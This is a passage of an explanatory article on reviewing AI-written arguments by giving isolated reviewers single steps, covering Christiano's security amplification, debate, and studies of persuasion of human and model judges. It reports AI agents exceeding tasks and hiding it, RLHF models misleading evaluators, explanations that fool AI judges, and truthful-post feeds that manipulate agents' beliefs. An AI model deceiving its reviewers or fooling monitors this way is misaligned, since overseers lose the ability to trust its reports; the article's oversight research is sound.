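# Reviewing an AI's argument by giving separate reviewers separate steps

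## What it means to review an argument in separate pieces

Separate review is a way to check an argument written by an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A coordinator, which may be a person or a program, divides the argument into steps and gives each step to a different reviewer. Each reviewer judges that step without seeing the rest of the argument. The coordinator then combines the verdicts into a decision about the conclusion. The usual alternative is whole-argument review, in which each reviewer reads the complete argument before judging it, much as a referee reads a journal article.

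The idea comes from Paul Christiano's writing on amplification, a proposal for handling hard questions by having many helpers each answer a small part. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), an independent copy of a model answers each subquestion. In his essay *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano also hopes that small enough pieces are too simple to contain an attack on whoever reads them. The research organisation Ought then tried something similar with people. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues showed participants single steps of arguments about film reviews.

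### Why a reviewer might want protection

Separate review takes more people and preparation than reading a report, and it would have little point if reviewers knew the author was honest, which they don't with current AI systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a public catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026). It lists cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) acted clearly against their users' intentions, and it held 44 incidents in mid-2026. In 25 of them the agent went beyond its task and tried to hide this, and in 5 it did things that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR picked many of these cases because they were interesting and took others from companies' own publications, so the figures don't show how common such behaviour is. METR also notes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident,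 since no agent managed to erase its logs, but someone who receives only a finished report usually has no logs to check.

A text can also mislead when its author has nothing to hide. Developers train many language models partly on human ratings, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a wrong answer can earn a good rating if it looks right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes 150 hours of tests with human evaluators. RLHF raised the evaluators' false positive rate, meaning how often they accepted wrong work as correct, by 24% on a question-answering task and by 18% on a programming task.

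Those models are old, but newer ones also show a gap between approval and accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini under several sets of standing instructions. On a test in which a challenger kept pressing the model to change its answers, it scored 81.9% when instructed to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when instructed to agree with the user. Yet people who discussed policy with the accuracy-first version, or took its advice on emails they were writing, found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Anyone choosing among these versions by user satisfaction would therefore have passed over the most reliable one. The accuracy scores and the ratings come from different tasks, however, so they don't prove that people prefer false answers.

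Readers may not be able to learn which AI to trust unless they find out which answers were correct. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI instructed to argue for a set answer. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Participants who never saw the correct answers followed the always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, a gap that Jones and colleagues don't count as a real difference. Flattery was the tactic most often associated with success. These were live conversations, in which the AI could respond to doubts as they came up, and a written report cannot do that. But the reviewer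 of a report is very often in the second group's position, with no correct answer to compare against until long after the decision.

### An invented example, and the terms that go with it

The following case is invented. An AI system writes a report urging a city to change the way it treats its drinking water. The report opens with a child who fell ill after drinking from the tap. It then addresses its reader, the city's chief engineer, as a professional who will grasp at once what the politicians have missed. After that comes the argument:

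1. The new method removes 99.9% of the listed germs at 20 °C.
2. The city's water contains only listed germs.
3. Water with 99.9% of its germs removed meets the standard.
4. The city's water averages 20 °C over the year.

From these the report concludes that the water will be safe all year.

That conclusion is the root claim, which the rest of the argument is meant to establish. The four statements are subclaims, each with its own evidence: laboratory trials for statement 1, a survey of water samples for statement 2, the text of the standard for statement 3, and twelve months of thermometer readings for statement 4. Together they form an argument tree, with the root claim at the top, the subclaims below it and the evidence at the bottom.

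The tree leaves out the sick child and the compliment to the engineer because neither supports any of the four statements. The compliment is an example of tailored persuasion, which is persuasion that an author adapts to what it knows about a particular reader. The appeal to professional pride would have to change for a councillor or a doctor, whereas a story about a child would work on almost anybody.

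Reviewers can check a tree in two ways. In a claim check, the reviewer judges whether one statement is true, given the evidence supplied for it. In a link check, the reviewer judges whether a conclusion follows, assuming its stated premises are true. For example, a reviewer doing a claim check on statement 4 looks at the thermometer readings and works out the average. A reviewer doing a link check on the root claim doesn't need the readings, because they accept all four statements, even the doubtful ones, and judge only whether those statements are enough to support the root claim. Ought made the same distinction in its instructions to participants, where the question for the top step of a tree began "Assuming all of the subclaims are true".

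A packet is everything that one reviewer receives: the step, its premises or evidence, the definitions needed and the question. For statement 1, the packet would contain the statement, the laboratory results, the list of germs and the question of whether the results support the statement. No packet includes the child or the compliment.

Suppose all four statements are true. The water might be 28 °C in July and 12 °C in January and still average 20 °C. Statement 1 covers water at 20 °C but not at 12 °C. If the method works less well in the cold, the January water can fall short of the standard, which would make the root claim false.

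Four reviewers doing one claim check each will not find this fault. Each correctly approves a true statement on good evidence. If the coordinator then applies the weakest-link rule, under which an argument passes only if its reviewers accept every step, the report still passes. The fault is a combination error, which lies in how the steps fit together rather than in any single step.

A link check can catch it. The reviewer gets the four statements and the root claim, and judges whether the claim follows from the statements. Statement 1 is about listed germs and statement 3 is about all the germs in the water, but statement 2 closes that gap. Nothing closes the gap between "at 20 °C" and "averages 20 °C". To see this, the reviewer doesn't need to know about water treatment, only that the temperature on a particular day can be far from the average. The AI can then try to fill the gap with a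 fifth statement, for instance that the method removes 99.9% of the listed germs at every temperature the city's water reaches. That statement needs evidence and a claim check of its own.

The reviewer might still miss the error, though. A tired reviewer may treat the two temperatures as one, just as the report does. The coordinator may also accidentally spoil the check by shortening statement 4 to "the city's water is at 20 °C" in the packet for the link check. That wording makes the inference much better, so the reviewer may reasonably approve it. Meanwhile, the reviewer of statement 4 has reasonably approved the original wording, so both reviewers have answered correctly, but about different sentences.

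The link reviewer has to see the premises, because nobody can judge an inference without them. In this small example, the four statements the reviewer sees amount to a summary of the case, which may seem like a lot for a check on a single step. But the reviewer sees none of the evidence and none of the report's prose. In a larger tree, where subclaims rest on further subclaims, each link check covers one junction, so the reviewer sees a smaller share of the argument.

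### Whole-argument review, debate and checking step by step

Under whole-argument review, the chief engineer reads the report from the first line. She sees statements 1 and 4 together, so she has a fair chance of thinking about January. But she also reads about the child and her own good judgment, and by the time she reaches statement 4 she may be looking for reasons to agree.

Debate keeps this kind of reader but gives her help. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system said the most true and useful things. Each system tries to win, and the scheme relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the water case, an opposing AI would only have to mention that the river is at 12 °C in January, and the engineer would no longer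 need to find the fault herself. However, the judge sees the whole exchange, including any persuasion either side uses.

Debate also differs from separate review in which parts of an argument get examined. Irving and colleagues give the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. Beaches and winter temperatures never come up. The debate follows one path down the tree of possible arguments, and the judge relies on two strong opponents to have chosen the path that matters. Separate review assigns a reviewer to every branch the coordinator has laid out, so it doesn't depend on an opponent to find the weak spot, but it requires many more judgments.

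Some forms of debate come closer to separate review. In recursive debate, the two systems narrow their disagreement until the human has only one small claim to settle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a dispute over a large piece of software that ends up depending on which version of a library is running, which the judge can look up without reading the software. As in separate review, the human judges one step without having to review the whole argument. But the debaters choose that step, and the verdict on it decides the whole debate.

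Brown-Cohen and colleagues mainly address a weakness in such schemes. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that an honest opponent cannot locate the flaw, even when both know there is one. Their remedy has the opponent attach a probability to each subclaim, but the protocol then rejects some correct arguments, those whose conclusion would flip if the probabilities changed slightly. Separate review has no debaters, but a similar problem can arise if the AI that wrote the argument also decides how to divide it into steps, because it can then give the reviewers questions that none of them can answer.

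In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) present a system of the same name that checks AI models' answers in a way that resembles separate review. It rewrites a solution as a chain of small changes and has an AI judge assess whether the stated justification covers each change. The judge also sees the full proof. On 95 proofs with deliberately planted errors, judges working this way caught 94.7%, compared with 83.2% for judges who assessed each proof as a whole. This is evidence for asking narrow questions, but it doesn't show whether isolating reviewers helps, because every judge could see the rest of the argument. Saldivar and Slivinski also concede that a term's meaning can shift gradually across a proof without a detectable change in any single step, and reviewers who each see only one step are surely worse placed to notice that.

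### The trade, and the order of the work

The benefit and the drawback of separate review both arise because nobody with a vote reads the report. Reviewers with a vote never see the child or the compliment, but nobody sees statements 1 and 4 side by side unless the coordinator arranges a link check. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge about their own method that dividing an interesting problem and solving the parts independently can be much less efficient than considering it whole. Their remark is about solving problems, not about how often separate reviewers miss faults that a single reader would have seen. No known experiment measures, on the same arguments, both how much manipulation the separation keeps out and how many combination errors it lets in.

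The coordinator therefore begins by asking whether the protection is needed. If the city can run a trial plant through January and test the water, it should do that, and the quality of the report's prose hardly matters. If no such test is available in time and the author may be unreliable, the coordinator splits the argument into a tree, with each step worded so that a stranger can judge it alone. The coordinator then prepares the packets and assigns them so that reviewers can't see one another's steps or compare notes, and combines the verdicts using the weakest-link rule or a less strict one. Before accepting the root claim, the coordinator still has to check how the steps fit together, and should plant known faults to measure how many go undetected.

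## How complete arguments sway the people and models who read them

A coordinator deciding whether to use separate review needs to know how much a complete argument distorts its readers' judgment. In the most useful experiments, some reviewers see only an answer, others see the same answer with an explanation, and researchers compare how many wrong answers each group approves. A plausible explanation lowers the rate at which AI reviewers reject wrong answers by about 13 percentage points on average. There is less evidence on people, and it is more mixed. None of these experiments divided an argument among reviewers, so they don't show whether doing so reduces the distortion.

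### What explanations do to human reviewers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates eight problems from a hard engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer. The participants knew the subjects but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. Each group had 25 people.

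| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The AI's full working | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but each group judged wrong answers only about a hundred times, so the difference could easily be chance. The full working made no difference to how often participants accepted wrong answers. Palod and colleagues call both kinds of explanation persuasive but not informative, which seems too strong, since participants who saw them judged slightly more answers correctly overall. The helpfulness ratings are more worrying, because they were a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When participants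 rated the AI's working as helpful, they accepted its answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgments were correct.

Incomplete explanations may do more harm than complete ones. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a program's output. Some assertions came with a comment in plain English. Comments gave no overall benefit. When a comment left out a condition that the assertion contained, programmers judged 54.3% of cases correctly, compared with 62.7% when there was no comment, and they felt more confident. (The drop in accuracy was statistically significant only in comparison with complete comments.)

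Most of the programmers' mistakes had little to do with the comments. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. For a function that returns the items two lists have in common, 92% of the programmers who saw the correct assertion approved it. Only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed that it fails when the first list contains a repeated item. The assertions were small and had no persuasive report around them, so protecting the programmers from persuasion would not have fixed the problem.

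People who read a whole chain of reasoning also tend to overlook missing steps. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one AI explanation each, defending a moral judgment about a picture and a short text. Many of the explanations contained planted errors. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66.3% of those with invented details, but in only 39.4% of those that skipped a necessary step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Confident wording cut the odds of noticing an error by roughly two fifths compared with neutral wording, but barely changed how much people agreed with or trusted the AI.

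The January fault in the water report is a skipped step of this kind. If readers of complete arguments miss most such gaps, a city loses less than it might seem by giving up whole-argument review. But Park and colleagues tested paid online workers on moral questions, and a chief engineer reading about her own waterworks would probably catch more of them.

Training models on human approval can make their incorrect work even harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports that models trained this way wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for.

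### Explanations that people could check

Other studies found that explanations helped, or at least did no harm. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked alone, and the others received a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Radiologists who also got step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

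The step-by-step reasoning didn't make radiologists more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis either. When GPT-4 was wrong, those who saw the reasoning followed its diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those with little or no explanation did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. Radiologists given a ranked list of five possible diagnoses did worse, following a wrong first choice in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. GPT-4's step-by-step version was wrong on only four of the 20 cases, so the 30.4% figure is rough.

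Unlike the exam participants, these radiologists were experts and had the scan in front of them, so they could compare each step of the reasoning with the image. Similarly, *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports that people who got explanations that picked out relevant passages of evidence and described how they bore on the verdict did not rely on wrong advice more than people who got no explanation. It also notes that smooth summaries had misled people in earlier research. A packet for a claim check should therefore contain the evidence itself, such as the thermometer readings, and not the AI's account of what the readings prove.

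Readers' trust in an explanation is a poor measure of how well they can judge it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants trusted an AI code-review tool more when it gave fuller explanations. The experiment did not test whether they could spot bad recommendations, so it does not show whether the extra trust was deserved.

### Facts as a means of persuasion

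The sick child and the compliment in the water report are easy to recognise as persuasion, but the most effective material in the largest study of AI persuasion was factual. The study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), consisted of three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The models tried to move participants towards a set position, and the researchers then compared participants' opinions, on a 100-point scale, with those of a control group.

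Models given a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points, the most of any strategy. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than the basic instruction. Across the strategies, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation correlated with its persuasive effect at r = 0.76, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change. The correlation is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99) because there were so few strategies to compare, and the strategies also differed in other ways. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point on average.

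The training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A reader who goes through a long report from start to finish and meets 25 factual claims in a row will not check them all, and a few false ones may make the case seem stronger.

Separate review can't remove the facts that make up an argument, but it can give each claim to a reviewer with time to check it and keep any one voter from seeing all the claims. It is unknown whether that cancels the effect Hackenburg and colleagues found. They measured opinions on political questions, where a change of mind isn't necessarily a mistake. Most of their results also come from live conversations, which were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. That implies the written message shifted opinions by about 7 points, which is still considerable.

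AI authors do not seem to be more persuasive than human ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant difference overall. Results varied widely between studies, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current models may well be more persuasive. On this evidence, though, a city would have about as much reason to protect its reviewers from a skilled human lobbyist's report as from an AI's.

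### Models as judges

A coordinator could also use AI models as reviewers. Developers already use them as judges to grade other models' answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 multimodal judges, which take in images as well as text, on questions about medical images, charts and photographs. Each judge saw the picture, the question and a proposed answer, and decided whether that answer was right without seeing the correct one. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

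The judges rejected an average of 42.4% of wrong answers presented without an explanation. Adding a plain justification lowered the rejection rate by 12.7 points, and adding a step-by-step rationale lowered it by 13.8. Arguments that used 41 deliberate persuasion techniques, including threats, lowered it by 12.5 points, so open persuasion did no better than an ordinary explanation. Judges also accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had first called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added.

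The judges also rejected fewer right answers, down from 23.3% to about 12%. This matters because a judge can get worse either by becoming less able to tell right answers from wrong ones or by becoming more willing to accept any answer.

Suppose a judge gives each of ten answers a mark out of 10. The five wrong answers get 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, and the five right ones get 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10. With a pass mark of 6, the judge approves one wrong answer and four right ones, so eight of its ten verdicts are correct. Now suppose that explanations lower its pass mark to 3 but don't change its marks. The judge can still tell the answers apart as well as before, but it now approves three wrong answers and all five right ones. The damage is easy to overlook because the number of correct verdicts has fallen only from eight to seven.

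A judge that had lost the ability to discriminate would give right and wrong answers similar marks. No pass mark would then separate them.

Cai and colleagues distinguish these two changes with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments. Let W be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and R the share of right answers that it rejects. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

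- discriminability: d′ = z(W) − z(R)
- criterion: c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

A lower c means a greater readiness to accept. Putting the average rejection rates into these formulas gives a d′ of about 0.54 for no explanation and 0.61 for a plain justification, almost no change, while c falls from about −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues did the calculation for each judge separately and also found that c moved clearly towards acceptance, while the average change in d′ was too small to distinguish from zero.

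A stricter standard for accepting answers should in principle help, and sometimes it did. When ten judges reading persuasive explanations were told to decide conservatively, their rejection of wrong answers rose by 25% on average. One judge's rejection rate rose by 22.7 points, but another's fell by 1 point, so anyone who uses this instruction has to test it on their particular model.

Text that looked like an explanation but had no specific content made judges slightly stricter, and explanations borrowed from a different question made them much stricter. The judges were therefore responding to specific support for the answer rather than to the amount of text. Across the 41 persuasion techniques, how rhetorical an explanation was did not correlate with how much it misled the judges. Removing flattery and emotional stories from a reviewer's packet may therefore achieve little if the packet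 still contains the author's plausible case for each claim.

Explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers by an average of about 20 points among the eight open models, which were mostly small, and by 4 to 13 points in four of the six proprietary models. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had explanations, although Luna showed the usual drop on a separate set of questions. Being able to answer a question protected the judges only partly. On a set of easy questions, which they answered correctly 93.2% of the time, persuasive explanations still lowered the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

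An advocate's skill still matters when the judge hears both sides. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models decide 15 legal disputes on which real appeal judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates, and three of them also served as judges. Each judge read one argument for each party, always from different advocates. Sides were assigned at random, so each advocate should have won half the time if only the merits mattered. In all 20 set-ups, the result depended partly on who had written the argument. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. These wins were not necessarily errors, because the disputes have no agreed right answer and a stronger advocate may sometimes have raised a better point.

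### True posts, unsupported conclusions

The experiments described so far concern arguments that state their conclusion openly. An author can also present only true statements and leave the reader to draw the wrong conclusion. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Liverpool, tested this on AI models in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. They built a system that selects true material about a public event and arranges it into a series of posts so that a chosen rumour seems to follow. No post states the rumour as fact.

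The researchers used 1,090 rumours, all false or unverified, from six events discussed on Twitter. One event was the siege of a café in Sydney. Posts about the siege described hostages inside and mentioned a count of 13 people. A model concluded that there were 13 hostages, but the posts did not establish that all 13 people were hostages.

Each of 14 models read a feed without knowing the rumour and reported how it interpreted the posts. The researchers then showed the model the rumour and asked whether the feed supported it, repeating the process five times for each rumour. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time, often after reporting high confidence in their first interpretation. None of the models was newer than Claude 4.5 Haiku, from October 2025, and several were small, so the rates may be lower for the best current models.

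Adding reviewers did not solve the problem. When the researchers took a majority vote of a model's five runs, the majority accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A separate judge model, given the original feed and all five reports complete with their reasoning, accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. All five reports came from the same feed, so their agreement added no new evidence, and the judge saw the same misleading arrangement. For the same reason, a city that asks five engineers to read the whole water report and vote may get the same mistake from all five.

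The arrangement of posts seems to matter more than any single post. In a separate test on 223 misleading feeds, Hu and colleagues removed the post that most influenced a model when read alone. This reversed the model's acceptance of the rumour in 15.5% of feeds on average, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random. But inserting these posts into ordinary reporting about the same event did not consistently make models believe the rumour.

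That result is encouraging for separate review, because a reviewer who sees one post doesn't see how the posts are arranged. But every post is true, so the fault is a combination error, and only a link check could find it. The researchers' final question, whether the feed supports the rumour, is already close to a link check, and the models usually got it wrong. A proper link check might do better, because the coordinator would list the premises plainly, without the order and wording that make the rumour seem likely, and the reviewer would not already have committed to an interpretation. Hu and colleagues didn't test either change.

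### A monitor that asks about one post at a time

Hu and colleagues tested a narrower question with a monitoring program built around GPT-4.1-mini. The program checks whether each post, if accurate, would establish the claim by itself. It raises an alarm when the feed as a whole strongly promotes a claim that no single post establishes. For example, it should raise an alarm if a feed strongly promotes the claim that an airport has closed using only posts about delayed flights and stranded passengers, but not if one of the posts quotes the official closure notice.

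The monitor raised an alarm on 91.1% of 158 misleading feeds and on 4.4% of 158 comparison feeds, which the researchers assembled from ordinary posts about the same events in chronological order. When the researchers gave the monitor's warnings to four models and also allowed them to answer "uncertain", the models' decisions became 5.6 to 29.0 points more accurate.

The gain is less impressive than it looks, because a model that never accepted any claim would have scored 66.4%. The test had 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and "uncertain" counted as a correct answer for a rumour. With the monitor's help, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on the version of the test where they did best. The researchers introduced the warning and the "uncertain" option together, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the improvement.

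The monitor also misses a lot of good support. When the researchers used the same procedure to build feeds around the 80 true claims, the monitor found a post that directly established the claim in only 38.8% of the feeds, though this was well above the 6.3% for rumours. Some of the remaining feeds may have lacked enough evidence. In others, the evidence may have been spread over several posts, which the monitor never combines. For example, establishing that a plane descended rapidly requires comparing two altitude readings from different times.

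## Why small isolated questions might be harder to exploit

Majority votes helped little in the rumour experiment because every run had read the same feed. Christiano's case for small questions starts from the same problem. If three reviewers each approve a wrong step one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, a majority will approve it less than three times in a hundred. That gain disappears if one argument fools all three. Christiano imagines a clever argument that persuades a copy of himself to sabotage the work it is doing with other copies. If ten copies saw the argument, it would persuade all ten.

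Christiano therefore distinguishes two problems. Reliability amplification combines people who occasionally go wrong by chance into a group that goes wrong less often, and adding members helps. Security amplification tries to make a group harder to attack than any of its members, which adding members doesn't achieve if they all read the same thing. He uses "attack" to mean a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating honestly with the people they work for.

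He developed the idea for use in iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues describe as a training scheme that combines solutions to easier subproblems into a training signal for harder ones. A model that learns to imitate people will also learn to fall for whatever fools them, so a weakness at the start could carry over to every later model. The reasoning about attacks also applies to a city judging one report, even though the city isn't training a model.

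### From small pieces to a safer group

The argument runs as follows:

1. Every question has some level of complexity, k.
2. A group can break a complex question into simpler ones, and break those down again, until it reaches questions too simple to divide. These have complexity k⁰.
3. Some inputs can corrupt a person who reads them. The simplest of these has complexity kᴬ.
4. If kᴬ is higher than k⁰, the group can keep dividing until every piece is simpler than kᴬ.
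5. No piece can then carry an attack, because even the simplest attack is more complex than any of the pieces.

Suppose the simplest attack that works on a single reviewer has complexity 60, and the group can split any report into pieces of complexity 40 or less. Even if the report has complexity 500, no reviewer sees a piece complex enough to contain an attack that works on them. An attack on the whole group would have to be more complex than one that works on an individual. Christiano hopes to repeat this by building a group out of groups, until any successful attack is too complex for anyone to find.

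Someone still has to divide the report, and a person who reads the whole report to do that is exposed to all of it. Christiano's solution is a procedure called meta-execution, in which nobody looks at the whole input, even to divide it. A worker might be asked whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], where each letter stands for a message that the worker can pass to somebody else without opening. In a note he later added to a 2016 essay on the subject, Christiano wrote that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

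Separate review is less strict, because the coordinator usually reads the whole report and a link reviewer reads the premises in full. A coordinator who is misled by the argument has no vote, but can still word the packets in its favour.

### Measuring complexity

Complexity here has little to do with length. Christiano imagines that someone asks him to come up with a question at random, using any strategy that isn't malicious. He might type random characters, think of something that happened to him, or start from all possible questions and flip coins to narrow them down. Half the time he would use a special strategy, which is to think of a random question and then pick one of the smaller questions that come up in answering it. The symbol µ(Q) stands for the probability that this whole process produces the question Q, and the complexity of Q is

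k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits. A question that comes up once in 1,000 draws has about 10 bits of complexity, and one that comes up once in a million has about 20. So an honest person might well ask a simple question, but a complex one would hardly ever come up unless somebody went looking for it. The same scale measures how hard an attacker has searched. An author who drew a million messages from this process and sent the most manipulative one would have applied about 20 bits of selection.

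The special strategy helps to show when a smaller question really is simpler than the one it came from. Suppose Q leads to N smaller questions, one of which is Q′. The process can reach Q′ by coming up with Q, using the special strategy (a chance of one half) and then picking Q′ from the N smaller questions (a chance of 1 in N). Other questions may lead to Q′ in the same way. If Qᵢ stands for each question that does, and each has N smaller questions, then

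µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

This guarantees that Q′ is simpler than Q as long as Q accounts for no more than 1/(2N) of the total probability of the Qᵢ. With 16 smaller questions, 2N is 32, or 2⁵, so someone who sees only Q′ must have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing Q. Q′ therefore has to leave out about 5 bits of information about where it came from. Christiano's example is the question of when some event happened, which might come up in asking whether the event helped cause the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu.

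A longer version of the water report might need 16 packets, one of which asks for the average of twelve temperature readings. If that question could equally well have come from any of a thousand reports, each report accounts for a thousandth of the total, far below 1/32, so the packet is at least 5 bits simpler than the report. But the packet for the link check on the root claim contains the main statements and the conclusion that the city's water will be safe all year, so the reviewer can guess almost at once what the report is about. The formula then doesn't guarantee that this packet is any simpler than the report, even though it is the packet that could expose the January fault.

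Christiano doesn't defend the details of this measure. He is sure that it's the wrong definition and expects somebody to find a better one.

### How small is small enough?

Christiano suggests searching for attacks to find out how complex they have to be. A person who invents a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce 2 million. He suspects that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. A dedicated team could therefore check the equivalent of 100 million random questions.

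He would be surprised if such a search turned up an attack on a careful reader, roughly a thoughtful AI researcher who knows about all the dangers anyone has thought of. He feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions contain no attack and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, but he doesn't know at what number between them attacks would start to appear. These are intuitions about an unusually well-prepared reader.

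William Saunders, later the first author of Ought's study, reads the two figures as sizes for the set of inputs that a person is ever allowed to see. The two readings fit together because probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 10⁸ different questions can each have a probability of 1 in 10⁸ or more. Saunders also worked out roughly how much material sets of these sizes allow:

| Kind of input | With 10⁸ possible inputs | With 10³⁰ possible inputs |
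|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Realistic packets are much larger. A 600-character packet, in the same general range as those in Ought's experiment, holds about 100 words. If 38 words of typical English allow 10³⁰ possibilities, 100 words allow about 10⁷⁹. Statement 4 of the water report has nine words and would just fit under the lower limit, but its evidence would not. If each of the twelve temperature readings could be any of 30 whole numbers, the readings alone would allow about 5 × 10¹⁷ possibilities.

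Nobody expects twelve temperatures to corrupt an engineer's judgment, so a packet above the limit isn't necessarily dangerous, but the argument can't show that it's safe. For packets of a realistic size, the argument supports only the weaker claim that an attack can't work if it doesn't fit in the packet. A 100-word packet can't hold a case that needs 2,000 words or depends on the order in which the facts arrive, but it can hold a single misleading sentence. Separate review should therefore protect better against the arranged posts of the rumour experiment than against a false but plausible explanation of one step.

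Saunders called the two situations high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight. With high bandwidth, a person can receive any input and has between 15 minutes and a day to deal with it. With low bandwidth, the person sees only inputs from a fixed, finite set and passes everything else along unopened. Because the set is finite, a table of the person's answers to every possible input could in principle replace them. Christiano's security argument is about low-bandwidth oversight, but separate review by people reading ordinary packets is high-bandwidth. Saunders also classed the experiments that Ought was then planning as high-bandwidth.

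### Ordinary-looking attacks

Christiano's 10⁸ figure is about messages that turn a cooperative person into a saboteur. A coordinator also has to worry about ordinary mistakes, since a reviewer who approves a false step is usually still cooperating. The Python programmers who failed to recognise half of the incorrect assertions were reading short pieces of code that nobody had designed to corrupt them. Even if 100 million questions contained no attack in Christiano's sense, reviewers would still answer a great many of them wrongly.

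Christiano's measure handles some short attacks well. A threat of only six words counts as complex because an honest questioner would almost never write it. Plausible explanations of wrong answers are a much bigger problem. Honest people write them all the time, so they can count as quite simple. In the tests on multimodal judges, ordinary explanations misled the judges about as much as open persuasion did.

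The measure also leaves out who reads the message, although people differ in what sways them, as Christiano acknowledges. An author that knows who will read a packet can look for the few words that work on that person. Otherwise, it needs words that work on almost anybody, which are presumably harder to find. Separate review has this advantage even when packets are longer than ten words.

Christiano says that dividing the review may not protect against an argument that is more convincing than it deserves to be. At some point somebody has to judge whether the argument is sound. He suggests doing this indirectly, by looking at a list of the steps that led to the conclusion and asking whether they should have convinced anyone. If the argument is bad but the list still looks convincing, one of the steps may contain something misleading, in which case the group can divide that step further. Alternatively,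 the list itself may be misleading, and so may a summary of how somebody judged the list, and so on at every level.

An argument of that second kind would survive any amount of further division. Christiano finds it hard to construct a plausible example, and he suspects that an argument that survives so much scrutiny may be convincing for good reasons. The water report is a modest counterexample. If the link reviewer misses the January fault, anyone who looks over the list of verdicts sees five approvals and no reason to object. Repeating the review at a higher level wouldn't help unless someone went back to the wording.

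### Harmless questions with a harmful result

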